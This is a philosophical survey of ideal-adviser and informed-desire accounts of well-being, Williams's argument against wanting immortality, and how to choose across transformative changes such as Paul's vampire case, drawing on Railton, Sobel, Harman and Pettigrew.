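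In his 1988 paper "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'", David Velleman objects that the same facts can reach the adviser as figures, a story, a film or a conversation, and each may leave him wanting something different. Statistics about nurses' pay and working hours might put someone off nursing, while an accurate film about one nurse might make him want to become one. Velleman doubts that any one presentation is the ideally vivid one. If none is, there may be no single answer to what a person would want if he had the facts.

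The adviser could of course see every presentation, but then the order might matter. Railton takes up the general worry about definite answers in a note, and offers two grounds for hope. We can often say how someone's desires would alter with a small change in belief, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him, so perhaps a long series of small changes leads all the way to A+. Also, people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so fixing all of A+'s beliefs might largely fix what he wants. Railton admits that both grounds depend on a "big if", and the first of them is that the order of the changes makes no difference, which Velleman gives us some reason to doubt. Still, Lonnie would presumably choose water whether he learned about dehydration from a chart or from a sick friend. Velleman's objection is much stronger against a complete ranking of possible lives than against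 particular pieces of advice like this one. (Whether such objections reach Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an advanced AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more, is a separate matter.)

### Is the adviser on the person's side?

Even if the adviser does understand everything, what he wants for someone needn't be good for that person. Shemmer gives the example of John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. We learn something about John's goals from this, but nothing about his neighbour's good. Similarly, an adviser might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self. We would think that he perversely wanted his actual self to suffer, not that hard work was good for his actual self.

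Shemmer argues that stipulating that the adviser is benevolent makes the account circular, because to be benevolent towards someone is to aim at his well-being, which the account is trying to define. He finds a similar fault in the suggestion that the adviser should want the same things for the actual person as for himself, except those the actual person wouldn't enjoy. That would stop the adviser from recommending fine wine to someone whose palate can't appreciate it, but only by relying on the notions of pleasure and well-being that the account was meant to explain.

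Railton's wording suggests a better answer. A+ considers what he would want to want if he were in A's place, so he may need only ordinary prudence. Someone who packs a warm coat for a journey doesn't need benevolence towards the traveller, because he expects to be the traveller. His prudence can consist of particular wishes, such as not wanting to be cold, which can be described without mentioning well-being. But this answer assumes that A+ would think of being A as something that could happen to him, and that assumption becomes less reliable the more the idealisation has changed him.

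Sobel's fourth objection is that an adviser used to vast knowledge and enormous powers of thought might regard a return to A's condition as many healthy people regard severe brain damage. He might think he would be better off dead. Railton's formula would then seem to imply that death was good for A, even if A was enjoying his life.

Railton's account suggests a reply. He warns that idealising a person may disturb the interests we are trying to measure, and that A+ may find it psychologically impossible to set aside the desires he has in his own situation. He thinks the theory needs some way of correcting for this. On this view, the adviser's horror at losing his powers shouldn't count, since A never had them. That seems right. But to know which of the adviser's reactions to discount, we already need some idea of what matters for A, and Railton would have to draw that idea from facts about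 A.

Rosati also argues that the adviser may lack authority for the person he advises. She assumes internalism, a version of the resonance constraint. It holds that something is good for a person only if, when calm and reasonably well informed, she would care that her fully informed self would be attracted to it. Norlin illustrates how this condition could fail with a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must empathise with her friends to understand how much this hurts them, but the woman herself may have no empathy. The adviser's wish that she be kinder might then move her no more than the wishes of an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would move someone who hates chocolate. According to Shemmer, Rosati thinks the woman could reply that this fully informed person isn't really her. Becoming fully informed might even have given her traits that she would find repugnant.

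One response is to reject the internalism. Sarch (2011) examines five arguments that Rosati gives for it and concludes that none succeeds. Rejecting it would restore the adviser's authority, but would also make it harder to protect present people from unsuitable ideals. If something can be good in itself for a person who is incapable of caring about it, the visitor's indifference to mathematics matters much less.

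In a 1997 thesis, *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu tries to answer Rosati's objection that the account identifies a person with her current motivations, though she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu proposes counting those ideals among her motivations. Norlin's tactless woman might want to be a good friend and not know how badly she is doing. The adviser would then be telling her how to live up to her own ideal. If she has no such ideal, Beaulieu's proposal doesn't help.

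Rosati herself allows the adviser authority even if he isn't, in the ordinary sense, the same person as the one he advises, as long as his standpoint answers to the concerns that led that person to look for better information. Lonnie-Plus easily passes this test, because Lonnie wanted to know how to feel better. The visitor might ask an adviser how to see more of his friends and be told to stop preferring them to strangers. However well informed, that answer wouldn't address the concern that made him ask.

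Loeb similarly argues that no single theory can do justice to both of the intuitions behind full-information theories. The first is that a person's good should have something to do with what motivates him, and the second is that a better-informed judge should be a better judge. But anything the judge learns can take his motives further from the person's own. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) quotes Loeb's conclusion that the fully informed counterpart would be too different from the person for the counterpart's motivations, even what he wants for the person, to seem relevant to the person's good.

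A defender can answer that much useful advice requires very little idealisation. Lonnie needs one fact about dehydration, and someone who differed from him only in knowing it would share all his loves and loyalties. This answer is convincing for that sort of advice, but not for recommending a radically different way of living, which would require the adviser who has lived thousands of lives.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, applies the worry to things that are good in themselves. David feels miserable abroad and thinks of turning on the radio, which has only boring news. He doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Would his idealised self want him to go? Zhuang argues that each way of answering causes trouble for Railton:

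- If outsiders can't tell what idealised David would want, David's good seems to rest on unexplained personal desires, and the account looks circular.
- If they can tell because David already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind and is not an independent fact.
- If they can tell because idealised David would become a music lover, that gives actual David no reason to go, since he may have no feeling for music at all.

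The charge of circularity is the weakest part of this argument, because there can be a fact about what David would want even if nobody else can work it out. The complaint about dependence on his state of mind also shows less than Zhuang needs. Railton means independence from what people think is good for David, and he expects a person's good to rest on facts like David's tastes.

The last possibility raises the fit problem directly. Railton's best reply distinguishes two Davids. One has never really listened to music but would love it once he heard it, and an adviser would send him to the festival because he already has the capacity to enjoy it. The other would be bored there whatever the band played. His adviser may adore music, but would presumably want to want something else if he were in that David's place. Zhuang is right that the adviser's own love of music isn't enough, and the repaired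 formula doesn't treat it as enough. But the formula relies on the adviser to keep that love from influencing what he wants for David, and Loeb and Shemmer doubt that we can take this for granted.

### Why idealise?

If facts about the person alone determine what is good for them, it is unclear why a theory needs an idealised adviser. Enoch presses this question in "Why Idealize?" (2005), which is about theories on which idealised responses make things good rather than detect that they are good. He compares idealising to charging a watch's battery before checking the time. Charging it makes sense because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the reading wrong, and there would be no such reason to charge it.

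Enoch argues that desire theorists face the same difficulty. If a person's desires make things good for him, his actual desires seem the natural ones to use, but they give absurd results, such as that milk is good for Lonnie. Idealised desires give better results. The obvious reason for preferring them is that an informed person is better at detecting what is good for him, but this implies that his good does not depend on his desires, which these theorists deny. Enoch also thinks that getting the right answers is not enough to justify idealising, since many different theories could be made to do so.

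Enoch also considers an appeal to ordinary practice. People try to imagine their options more fully before choosing, and they trust the desires that result. Enoch thinks the best explanation is that they believe, rightly or wrongly, in values that exist independently of their desires. He concedes that his argument doesn't defeat theorists who openly revise ordinary beliefs about value. Sobel counts Railton among them, so the objection has less force against Railton than against a theorist who claims to describe what everyone already means.

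Sobel answers the main objection by giving another reason to idealise. Information gives a person a more accurate idea of what an option would be like, and the desires that count should be desires for the option as it is. A company testing which ice cream people like best may vary the order of the flavours and have people clean their palates between samples. It can run the test double-blind, with no favoured answer in mind. These precautions make sure that people respond to the ice cream and not to that morning's toothpaste, and they don't presuppose that one flavour is objectively best. Sobel adds that idealising would be a foolish way to rig the account towards a favoured answer, since critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want.

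This seems a good answer to Enoch's analogy. The idealisation tracks the nature of the options, and the person's liking can still settle which is best for him. Enoch returned to the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* but remained unpersuaded. His objection isn't about fit or the limits of information, but a theorist's reason for idealising also determines how far the idealisation should go. Sobel's reason supports correcting Lonnie's picture of the milk, but not giving him new likings unless he couldn't understand some option without them.

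Murphy would drop the idealisation and count the satisfaction of a person's actual desires. Such a theory has to explain why milk isn't good for Lonnie. One explanation, which Fumagalli attributes to Chris Heathwood, is that satisfying an ill-informed desire can frustrate the person's other, weightier desires. Lonnie wants milk, but he wants much more to stop feeling ill. This explanation doesn't involve an adviser, so nobody has to ask whether the adviser understands him or wishes him well.

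This theory has more difficulty with goods that a person has never thought of wanting. Suppose Sobel has no desire for pineapple now but would love it if he tasted it. Eating some still seems to benefit him. An actual-desire theorist can say that he will want it after the first bite, or that he already wants to eat things he would enjoy. The monk who can't picture life at the grange is a harder case, because he may have no desire, even a general one, that leaving would satisfy. Murphy's theory protects present people very well from other people's ideals, but it can also limit what is good for them to the narrow range of things they happen to know about.

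Rosati thinks the problem is more fundamental than idealisation, and has since written that there are "pretty conclusive reasons" to reject every desire theory of welfare. Fumagalli defends a position between Murphy's and Railton's. He distinguishes people's actual preferences, the preferences they are able to form from accurate information and careful judgement, and the preferences they would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. He thinks welfare consists in satisfying the second kind, which he calls informed, and regards the fully idealised version of the theory as untenable.

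Fumagalli allows that informed preferences may be incomplete and even partly inconsistent, and that the amount of information required may vary with the person and the choice. Critics object that nobody can say which preferences count as informed without making value judgements. He replies that information and consistency come in degrees, so it isn't troubling in itself if choosing a house requires more of both than choosing lunch. He grants that not every standard will reliably track welfare, so the theory still needs a way to identify the ones that do.

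Lowering the standard avoids much of Sobel and Rosati's case against full information, as Murphy and Norlin both recognise. Nobody has to live thousands of lives or forget them in between. It also makes the adviser much more like the person advised. The monk could spend a month at the grange and then choose, and the preferences that settled the matter would be his own. The visitor could spend a month in the reformer's settlement and learn how tired and lonely it makes him. That would acquaint him with the 2 in the table of welfare levels, which is the score of an unaltered person living there. To become acquainted with the 9 in the same way, he would first have to let the reformer alter him, and the preferences he then formed would be those of the altered being.

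## Williams on a life without end

Over a long enough life, people might come to differ from their present selves as much as the reformer's residents differ from the visitor, even if nobody alters them. The philosopher Bernard Williams considered such lives in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), where he argued that nobody has reason to want to live for ever. Part of his argument concerns what a person can hope for from a future self whose aims he doesn't share.

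The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos's father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tried out an elixir on her that gave her roughly what Calypso offered Odysseus. She has stayed the same age for three hundred years, living under a series of names with the initials EM. (Williams gives her age as 42, but *Immortality and Boredom* (Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) follows a correction by Rosati and gives it as 37.) By now she is cold, bored and indifferent to everything. She says that even singing is no different from silence in the end. She stops taking the elixir and dies, and a young woman destroys the formula while some older men protest.

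### Reasons to go on living

Williams first explains why death is usually a misfortune, against the argument of Epicurus and Lucretius that it can't be bad for the person who dies. He distinguishes two sorts of desire. Conditional desires are for things a person wants on the assumption that they will be alive, so someone who hopes to die soon can still want painkillers in the meantime. Categorical desires give a person a reason to be alive, as when a father wants to see his daughter grow up or a writer wants to finish a novel. Death is bad for these people because it frustrates their categorical desires. Elina may still have conditional desires, such as wanting a warm coat in winter, but she no longer has any categorical ones.

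People who always had categorical desires would always have a reason to postpone death, but Williams denies that this gives them a reason to live for ever. He sets two conditions that an endless future must meet for a person to reasonably hope for it. The identity condition is that "it should clearly be *me* who lives for ever". The aims condition is that the future life, as the person looks forward to it, is suitably related to the aims he now has in wanting to survive.

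Nobody has an aim that takes infinitely long to achieve, so the aims condition can't require a person to spend an endless life on his present projects. Altshuler (2015), in *Immortality, Identity, and Desirability*, therefore takes the condition to require that new desires keep giving him reason to go on living, and that these desires connect with his present ones in a way he can foresee. Without that connection, he would have no more reason to care about satisfying his future desires than about satisfying his neighbour's.

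Interpreters disagree about how the two conditions fit together. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin take Williams to hold that remaining the same person requires a stable set of categorical desires, which would make a complete change of aims a kind of death. Altshuler thinks Williams has a broader view of identity and that his argument depends mainly on the aims condition. This reading makes the argument more useful against the reformer, because it allows the visitor to survive his alteration and still have no reason to want it. Aristotle's argument from survival needed the much stronger premise that nobody could survive such a change.

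### The dilemma

Williams's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Over an endless life, a person's character either stays fixed or keeps changing.
2. If it stays fixed, only a limited range of aims can engage her. In time she will achieve or tire of them all, and boredom will leave her no reason to go on.
3. If it keeps changing, new aims can replace the old ones indefinitely, but eventually they will bear no suitable relation to the aims she has now.
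4. She has no reason now to want a future of either sort.
5. So she has no reason now to want to live for ever.

The conclusion is compatible with wanting a very long life. *The (un)desirability of immortality* (Pereira and Timmerman, 2020) reconstructs the argument as implying only that there is some time beyond which a person now has no reason to go on living, and this could be thousands of years away.

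Williams also relies on a different judge in each case. When the immortal's character stays fixed and she runs out of aims, she herself finds her life empty, as Elina does. When her character keeps changing, the later person may be absorbed in what she does and glad to be alive, but Williams rejects that future on behalf of the person who exists now.

### Would a fixed character run out?

Three hundred years seems too short to use up everything of interest. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin find it remarkably pessimistic to suppose that anyone in Elina's position would have lost all her categorical desires. They quote Rosati's observation that some people seem to find just about everything interesting, and that nothing necessarily stops people with narrow interests from continuing to enjoy them. The objection matters because Williams thinks something similar to Elina's boredom would happen to almost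 anyone with a human character.

John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in 1994 by distinguishing two kinds of pleasure. A person wants a self-exhausting pleasure, such as reaching the top of Everest, only once or a few times. A repeatable pleasure, such as hearing a favourite song, stays good as long as one leaves enough time between repetitions. Someone who played the song on a loop would soon hate it, but someone with a varied and well-spaced supply of music, food, sex and prayer might never tire of them.

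Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin support this with a remark by Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for sixty-two years and still loved it. But wanting water is a standard example of a conditional desire, and hardly anyone stays alive in order to drink it. Fischer needs pleasures that are both repeatable and worth living for. His example is an endless, comfortable life with good meals and beautiful music every week and great sex once a month. He grants that this life lacks love, friendship and achievement, and claims only that someone living it would have some reason to prefer it to dying.

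This is plausible, but a pleasure may stop being a reason to live even if it stays pleasant. Altshuler gives the example of a man who fervently wants a second date. After enough years of dating, a second date may be just something to do on a Saturday night. Many categorical desires might become conditional in this way. Mitchell-Yellin (2021) recasts Williams's argument in terms of values, so that the danger is losing everything one takes to be worthwhile. Fischer's pleasures would avert this danger only while the person still thought them worth having.

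Projects may last better than pleasures. People keep writing novels and new diseases keep appearing, so a reader or a medical researcher need never finish. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin suspect that Williams's supporters picture an immortal in a library with a large but fixed number of books. Shelly Kagan, who supports Williams, accepts that there would always be unseen paintings, but thinks that after seeing billions of great works, a person would find no new one that could engage them afresh.

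For Kagan to be right, the value of each new work must eventually reach zero, not just keep falling. Suppose the second novel a person reads is worth half as much to her as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The total value of her reading then grows without limit, although the thousandth novel, worth a thousandth of the first, may give her too little pleasure to motivate her. Pereira and Timmerman add that nobody has a principled way to say how fast the value should fall. Some goods, such as friendship, don't seem to follow this pattern. Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin point out that it would be bizarre for someone to say that she had had many friends and had got what there was to get out of them.

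Christopher Belshaw thinks bad memory would help an immortal avoid boredom. Someone is bored by his twentieth *Hamlet* partly because he remembers the other nineteen, and an immortal with an ordinary human memory would forget most of them. She could keep the same character and love of the theatre, so she might well satisfy the aims condition. Roy Perrett finds this sort of life "nauseating", because she would forget her progress along with her boredom and achieve the same things again and again. His complaint has most force against projects like inventing calculus, where being the first to succeed matters, and less against going to see *Hamlet*.

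Thaddeus Metz denies that boredom would make a life pointless. He argues that Mother Teresa's life would still have had meaning if she had found her work utterly tedious, because she helped so many people. That would give her a reason to go on, but the reason might be that her life was good for other people and not for her.

So Williams hasn't shown that boredom is inevitable. Gorman defends a weaker claim, that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy living for ever but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. Pereira and Timmerman reply that refusing is also a gamble, since it risks missing an infinite amount of good. The bet is also worse if one can't get out of it, so Gorman's caution seems much more reasonable for an immortal who couldn't die at all than for Elina, who could stop taking the elixir.

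### Changing by steps

Pereira and Timmerman test the worry about changing characters with a case from Jeff McMahan. You are twenty and have an illness that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more years, which you can expect to be happy, but it would radically change your personality. You would hate the sports you now like, drop your closest friends for people you now find annoying, and work on projects that now seem bizarre to you. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse.

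Suppose all the years are equally good and concern is again proportional to c, the share of psychological connections that survive. The treatment is then worth 60c and refusing it is worth 5, so refusing makes sense only if c is below one twelfth. For someone who kept most of his memories, c would probably be higher than that. If he still refuses, he must be giving his friendships and projects much more weight than they would get in a simple count of connections. Ben Bradley thinks this is a mistake, and that constancy of character makes no difference to a person's self-interest as long as he survives.

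The treatment also works abruptly, whereas an immortal, as several of Williams's critics stress, might change no faster than people do now. In an ordinary life, aims change gradually, often because the person has thought about them, and new projects grow out of old ones. People accept such changes and sometimes welcome them. Sophie-Grace Chappell compares a person's projects to the threads in a rope, which overlap though none runs its whole length. She concludes that a woman of thirty has reason to care about herself at a thousand.

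A woman with ten aims might give up the oldest every decade, for reasons that seem good to her, and take up a new one. She would keep nine of the ten from each decade to the next, but after a century none of the original ten would be left. At the start of every decade she would have plenty of reason to live through it. But as Altshuler points out, always having a reason to go on living is different from having a reason to want to live always. Williams could accept everything Chappell says about the overlapping threads and still deny that the woman has reason now to care about her thousandth year.

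Chappell might answer that concern can pass along the rope. Many people care what happens to their grandchildren's children partly because they care about their grandchildren, who will love those children. As a crude model, suppose that each decade of the woman's life is equally good, and that her present concern falls by a tenth with every decade. An endless life is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10 to her, as much as a century lived with her present aims. In this model she always has some reason to want more life, which Williams denies, but the years after Elina's three centuries supply only about 4 per cent of the total value.

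Gradual change isn't always reassuring either. Marya Schechtman argues that someone can lose his identity slowly as well as quickly, and uses Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman who expects to lose his socialist ideals with age. According to Altshuler, Schechtman requires only that the older man consider his youthful ideals when he decides what to do and recognise them as his own. He doesn't have to live by them. If he gives them no weight at all, it is much as if the young man had died. Altshuler suggests that the nobleman might even prefer a sudden transformation, which would at least spare him from slowly losing everything he believes in.

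Peter Goldie thinks this constrains growing up too much. Many youthful aims are foolish, and people need to be able to leave them behind. The old nobleman may be ashamed of his early plans, but he can be ashamed of them only because they were his, so his shame implies that he survived.

Altshuler points out that Schechtman and Goldie judge from different times. Schechtman looks forward with the young man, who dreads what he will become, while Goldie looks back with the old man, who wonders why he worried. Most people do both, but Altshuler thinks that only the forward-looking judgement can help someone decide whether to want an endless life. Anyone who plans to live through the changes first and judge afterwards will never get to judge, because there are always more changes to come.

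### The reformer's alterations

An immortal whose character keeps changing is like one of the reformer's altered residents, except that the passage of time changes him. Suppose the visitor would survive being altered and would then score 9 in the settlement. The adaptation claim is then true, and the score is his. On Williams's view, he may still have no reason to want a life of proofs, because nothing he now cares about leads him towards one. Once altered, he might be delighted. That would show that the settlement suited him and perhaps, as Goldie argues about shame, that he was still the same man, but not that he had a reason to agree beforehand.

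The aims condition allows some alterations. A composer who never has enough hours might be glad to need no sleep, since she could write more music. The same change would do little for the visitor, who likes his evenings with friends and has no particular use for the extra hours. This helps with the resonance constraint, which ties a person's good to his favourable attitudes but doesn't settle which alterations to him it should allow. Williams suggests allowing those that a person can see beforehand as serving his present aims or growing out of them.

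Even a change that serves someone's aims at first may lead to a life he can't foresee. Altshuler imagines that if he suddenly gained the power of flight, he might walk around for a few days out of habit but would soon be flying. A new immortal might carry on with her old projects for a while and then drift into an existence she can't now imagine, perhaps one in which she doesn't need to give her life an overall shape. Altshuler calls the wish for immortality a "desire without contours" and wonders whether anyone can really have it. Burley (2009), in *Immortality and Meaning*, argues that neither Williams nor Chappell has firm grounds, and suspects that the whole debate lacks a coherent basis. Both doubts apply more to endless life than to the settlement, since the reformer can at least describe the settlement's daily routine.

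### Is the aims condition too strict?

Pereira and Timmerman report an objection by David Benatar that applies to anyone who relies on the aims condition. Young children have almost none of the aims they will have as adults. One of the two authors wanted to be a professional footballer as a boy and had no idea what a philosopher was, and he would have found his actual future alienating. Yet it would be absurd to say that he had no reason, for his own good, to grow up. If a child can have reason to become an adult with quite different aims, it is hard to see why a man of thirty can't have reason to live another three hundred years, and then three hundred more. (Nick Bostrom also compares becoming posthuman with growing up.)

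A defender of Williams could apply the condition only to immortal lives, but Pereira and Timmerman reasonably call that ad hoc. Gorman reads Williams in a way meant to avoid holding immortal lives to a higher standard than mortal ones, but this reading supports only the weaker claim about betting. Another defence is that someone whose future fails the condition may go on living but isn't rationally required to. This is hardly better, because it would still imply that a healthy child with a good life ahead has no particular reason to live it.

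A more promising answer separates hope from benefit. Williams asks whether a series of disconnected lives "could be an object of hope to one who did not want to die". A baby can't hope for adulthood, but may still benefit from reaching it. If so, failing the aims condition shows that a person has no reason, from his present point of view, to look forward to a future, but not that the future would be bad for him. But on this answer, Williams's argument no longer proves that the settlement isn't good for the visitor. To get that conclusion from the aims condition, one would have to add something like the resonance constraint, and the child's case is then a problem for that constraint too.

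The boy and the nobleman also differ in how much they have to lose. The boy had held his plan to play football for a few years and organised little around it, and he probably wanted to grow up anyway. The nobleman's ideals were central to his life. This suggests weighing the loss of present aims against the gains, and counting it more heavily for some people than for others, instead of making the connection a strict requirement. The loss is close to nothing for a baby and small for the boy, so a good adult life easily outweighs it. For the visitor it includes his special attachment to his friends, and the reformer would have to show that the gain from 6 to 9 was worth that to him.

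## Paul's vampires and the testimony of people who have changed

The visitor can't try the altered residents' life without becoming one of them, but he can ask residents who used to be outsiders. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known reason for trusting such people. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to prefer it. Mill used this test to rank the pleasures of the intellect above those of the body. He discounted a pig's contrary opinion because the pig, unlike Socrates, knows only one of the two kinds of pleasure.

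The former outsiders have lived both lives, so they seem to be competent judges in Mill's sense, but experience can change what a judge likes as well as what he knows. Someone who gives up sugar in his tea may find after a few months that sweet tea disgusts him. Suppose he used to rate his enjoyment of sweet tea at 8 and unsweetened tea at 3, and these scores have now swapped. He knows both drinks well and sincerely prefers the unsweetened one, yet he gets exactly as much pleasure from his tea as before. If he had taken up sugar instead of giving it up, he would have reached the opposite verdict.

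Mill saw part of this problem. He knew that many people who love intellectual pleasures when they are young sink into indolence later, and he replied that they have lost the capacity for the higher pleasures by the time they choose the lower ones. This seems fair, but a resident who can no longer feel the pull of an evening with friends is disqualified in the same way. Mill needs judges who still have the capacity for both pleasures, and an alteration that removes one capacity can't produce them. (Sobel's doubts about an adviser who remembers thousands of lives are less pressing here, because these judges have to remember only two.)

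### An offer from the undead

In Oxford University Press' *Vampires and life decisions*, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. One painless bite would permanently give you immortal strength and speed and intense new sensations. You would have to avoid sunlight, sleep in a coffin and drink blood, though only from humanely farmed animals. All your friends, whose lives and interests were much like yours, have already accepted. They say that their lives have a meaning they never had before and that they would never go back, but that they can't really explain it to a human.

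Paul calls such an experience transformative because you have to undergo it to know what it will be like for you, and because it changes your core preferences. A transformative choice is one whose outcome has both features. These features can also occur separately. When you first taste durian, you learn something you couldn't have learned from a description, but your values probably don't change. A few years in the police may change a recruit's values in ways that a psychologist could have predicted and an older officer could have described to him.

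Paul concludes that you can't rationally accept or refuse the offer based on what life as a vampire would be like for you, because you don't know what it would be like. But the change in preferences would be a problem even if you did know. A perfect description of a vampire's night might disgust you and delight your later self, and you would still have to decide whose reaction counts. Paul thinks many real decisions have this structure, including whether to have a first child.

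Paul suggests choosing by whether you want to discover who you will become. You can know now whether you are curious about that, so you can base the decision on it. But you still wouldn't know whether the change would be good for you, since a curious person might become miserable and an incurious one might miss something wonderful.

### What the vampires can tell you

The vampires' testimony is still useful. In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul adds your family to the friends who have already changed, and all of them are enthusiastic. If most of them bitterly regretted the bite, you would have a strong reason to refuse it, so their enthusiasm must give you some reason to accept it. It is good evidence that the life has no hidden misery, that it suits the beings who live it and, because they used to be like you, that you would be glad too. In the settlement, this kind of evidence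 would support the adapted being's score of 9.

Some of what they report may also matter to you as you are now. A vampire may mention that her migraines have stopped, or that she still plays chess with her brother every night. You can already value both. She may be just as truthful when she talks about the taste of blood, but that doesn't appeal to anything you like now.

The vampires' gladness can't show on its own that becoming vampires was good for them. They would be equally glad whether the bite had given them a better life or a taste for whatever life came next. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* raise the same doubt, because the state conditions them to like their place. If the people who refused the bite are all glad too, each group sincerely approves of its own choice by its own standards.

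A hedonist could largely trust the vampires when they say they are better off, since they remember how they felt as humans. Their testimony counts for less if a person's good has to connect with what he cares about before the change.

### Harman on being glad you did it

You might nevertheless reason that you should accept the bite because, if you do, you will be glad you did. People often reason like this. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad of it the next day, which seems perfectly sensible.

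The same reasoning looks much worse in other cases. Harman imagines the parents of a deaf baby deciding whether to give him a cochlear implant. Without it, he will probably become a happy deaf adult, with a character and friendships that his deafness has helped to shape. His parents will love him as he is, and neither they nor he will wish he had become a very different person. If their future gladness settles the matter, they should refuse the implant. A fourteen-year-old considering having a baby can likewise predict that she would love the child and never wish him away. A pregnant woman could use the same reasoning to decide against an abortion. And someone who doesn't mind being lazy might join the Army Reserves because it would make her tough and respectful of authority, and make her value those traits.

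Harman sets aside cases where the later gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. For example, a drug might make someone happy with terrible decisions, but nobody thinks that is a reason to take it. The parents' gladness, however, would be reasonable and well informed. A principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires could justify reasoning from it. Under this principle, if you reasonably believe that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the facts, you should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs has some appeal. If I know that tomorrow, with at least as much evidence, I will reasonably be 90 per cent confident of rain on Friday, I should presumably be 90 per cent confident today.

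Harman argues that one principle can hold without the other because beliefs always aim at the truth, whereas what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. At thirty, the woman who had a baby at fourteen can reasonably be glad that her child exists, even if she admits that things would have gone better overall had she waited. At fourteen she doesn't yet have this child to love, so her later reason for being glad is not yet a reason for her.

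A simpler complaint is that the girl will be glad whatever she does. If she waits, she will love a later child instead. Harman agrees that this shows something is wrong, but it doesn't show what. One could still conclude that both choices are reasonable, and Harman thinks that having a baby at fourteen is not. Choosing the option that would make you gladder doesn't help either. Harman's example is Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet if Mary had the child, she would be intensely glad of him, and nobody is that glad of a prudent decision not to have one.

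Harman still approves of her own reasoning about the paper, because working really was the better option, and this explains both why she should do it and why she would be glad. Future gladness is usually a sign of what one should do, but other facts can cancel it. Two that she lists are that the gladness would come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The second fits the vampires very well.

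Philip Pettit worried that Harman had refuted the principle only for cases involving love. Harman answers that once the general principle has failed, there is no reason to accept a narrower one. This seems too quick, because a narrower principle might hold when the later self has simply learned more. But that principle wouldn't apply to the vampires, who also care about different things than they did before.

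Harman's use of the deaf child is more contentious, because she believes that being deaf is considerably worse than being able to hear, which some deaf advocates reject. Her case against Reflection for Desires needs only the weaker claim that the parents aren't required to prefer refusing the implant. But the further claim that someone's later gladness would mislead her requires a standard of what is better for her that is independent of that gladness. Most people will accept such a standard for Mary, but there is no agreed standard for vampires. Harman's argument therefore shows that you can't infer from later gladness that you should accept the bite, though it may still be true that you should.

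Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks the reasoning is mistaken even about ordinary evenings, because it makes the wrong comparison. He imagines a cafeteria with two menus. On the first, you take a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then you get the sorbet. On the second, you take a pill that makes you hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. Whichever menu you choose, you will prefer the ice cream. If the sorbet and the ice cream score 8 and 9 after the first pill, and 1 and 2 after the second, the first menu gives you 8 and the second gives you 2. You should obviously take the first, although you will wish you had the ice cream, and although anyone who took the second would be glad they got the ice cream rather than the sorbet.

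On this view, what matters about the later selves is how highly the vampire values her life as a vampire, compared with how highly you would value your human life if you kept it. The vampire's preference for being a vampire over being human doesn't matter.

### Rules for choosing between standards

Suppose the visitor rates staying as he is at 6, and would go on rating it at 6 if he stayed. By his present values, the life of an altered resident scores 2. By the values he would have after the alteration, it scores 9. (The 2 now measures what he thinks of the altered life, and not how he would fare in the settlement unaltered.)

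One rule is to go by the visitor's present values, so he stays. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) supports a similar view, that a person has a reason to do something if and only if it fulfils one of his current desires or is a means to fulfilling one. This view can still allow for prudence, because people have current desires about the future. If the visitor now cares about being content later, his score of 2 already partly reflects how content he would be. The rule works less well for someone who doesn't care enough about his future. Pettigrew describes Erik, who can pay £50 now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't enjoy it then. It would be odd for him to plan his old age around his current tastes.

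Judging by people's later values avoids this mistake. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use such a rule to decide when a government may nudge people (steer their choices without removing any options). A nudge is legitimate if people who think clearly about it afterwards judge that it made them better off. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses an objection by Paul and Sunstein. Suppose a government nudges a man who prefers to be childless into adopting. He comes to love the child and approves of the nudge, so it passes the test. Yet the government steered him towards something he didn't want, and the nudge passes only because it changed what he wants.

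Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, gives a more careful rule. He considers someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries, and being married if he doesn't. Bykvist argues that what counts is how a person feels about a life while leading it, and that how he would have felt about a life he never led is irrelevant. So the husband's envy of bachelors doesn't matter, and one should compare his feelings about marriage as a husband with his feelings about bachelorhood as a bachelor.

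If we apply this rule simply to the visitor, we compare 9 with 6 and conclude that he should change. But the life in which he changes also includes the years before the alteration, when he dreads it. If those years count as part of leading that life, his present 2 gets some weight, and the rule's answer is less clear.

A more cautious rule requires present and later values to agree. It blocks the alteration, which the visitor favours only afterwards, but it also blocks every change that a person has to undergo in order to appreciate. Nor is agreement enough to justify a change, as Pettigrew shows with another potential parent. Before deciding, she rates parenthood at 128 and a childless life at 120. If she adopts, her whole outlook will darken, and she will rate parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. If she doesn't, her ratings will stay the same. She prefers parenthood before and after,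 whatever she does. But she would do better to remain childless, with a slight regret and a life she rates at 120, than to adopt and live a life she rates at 12.

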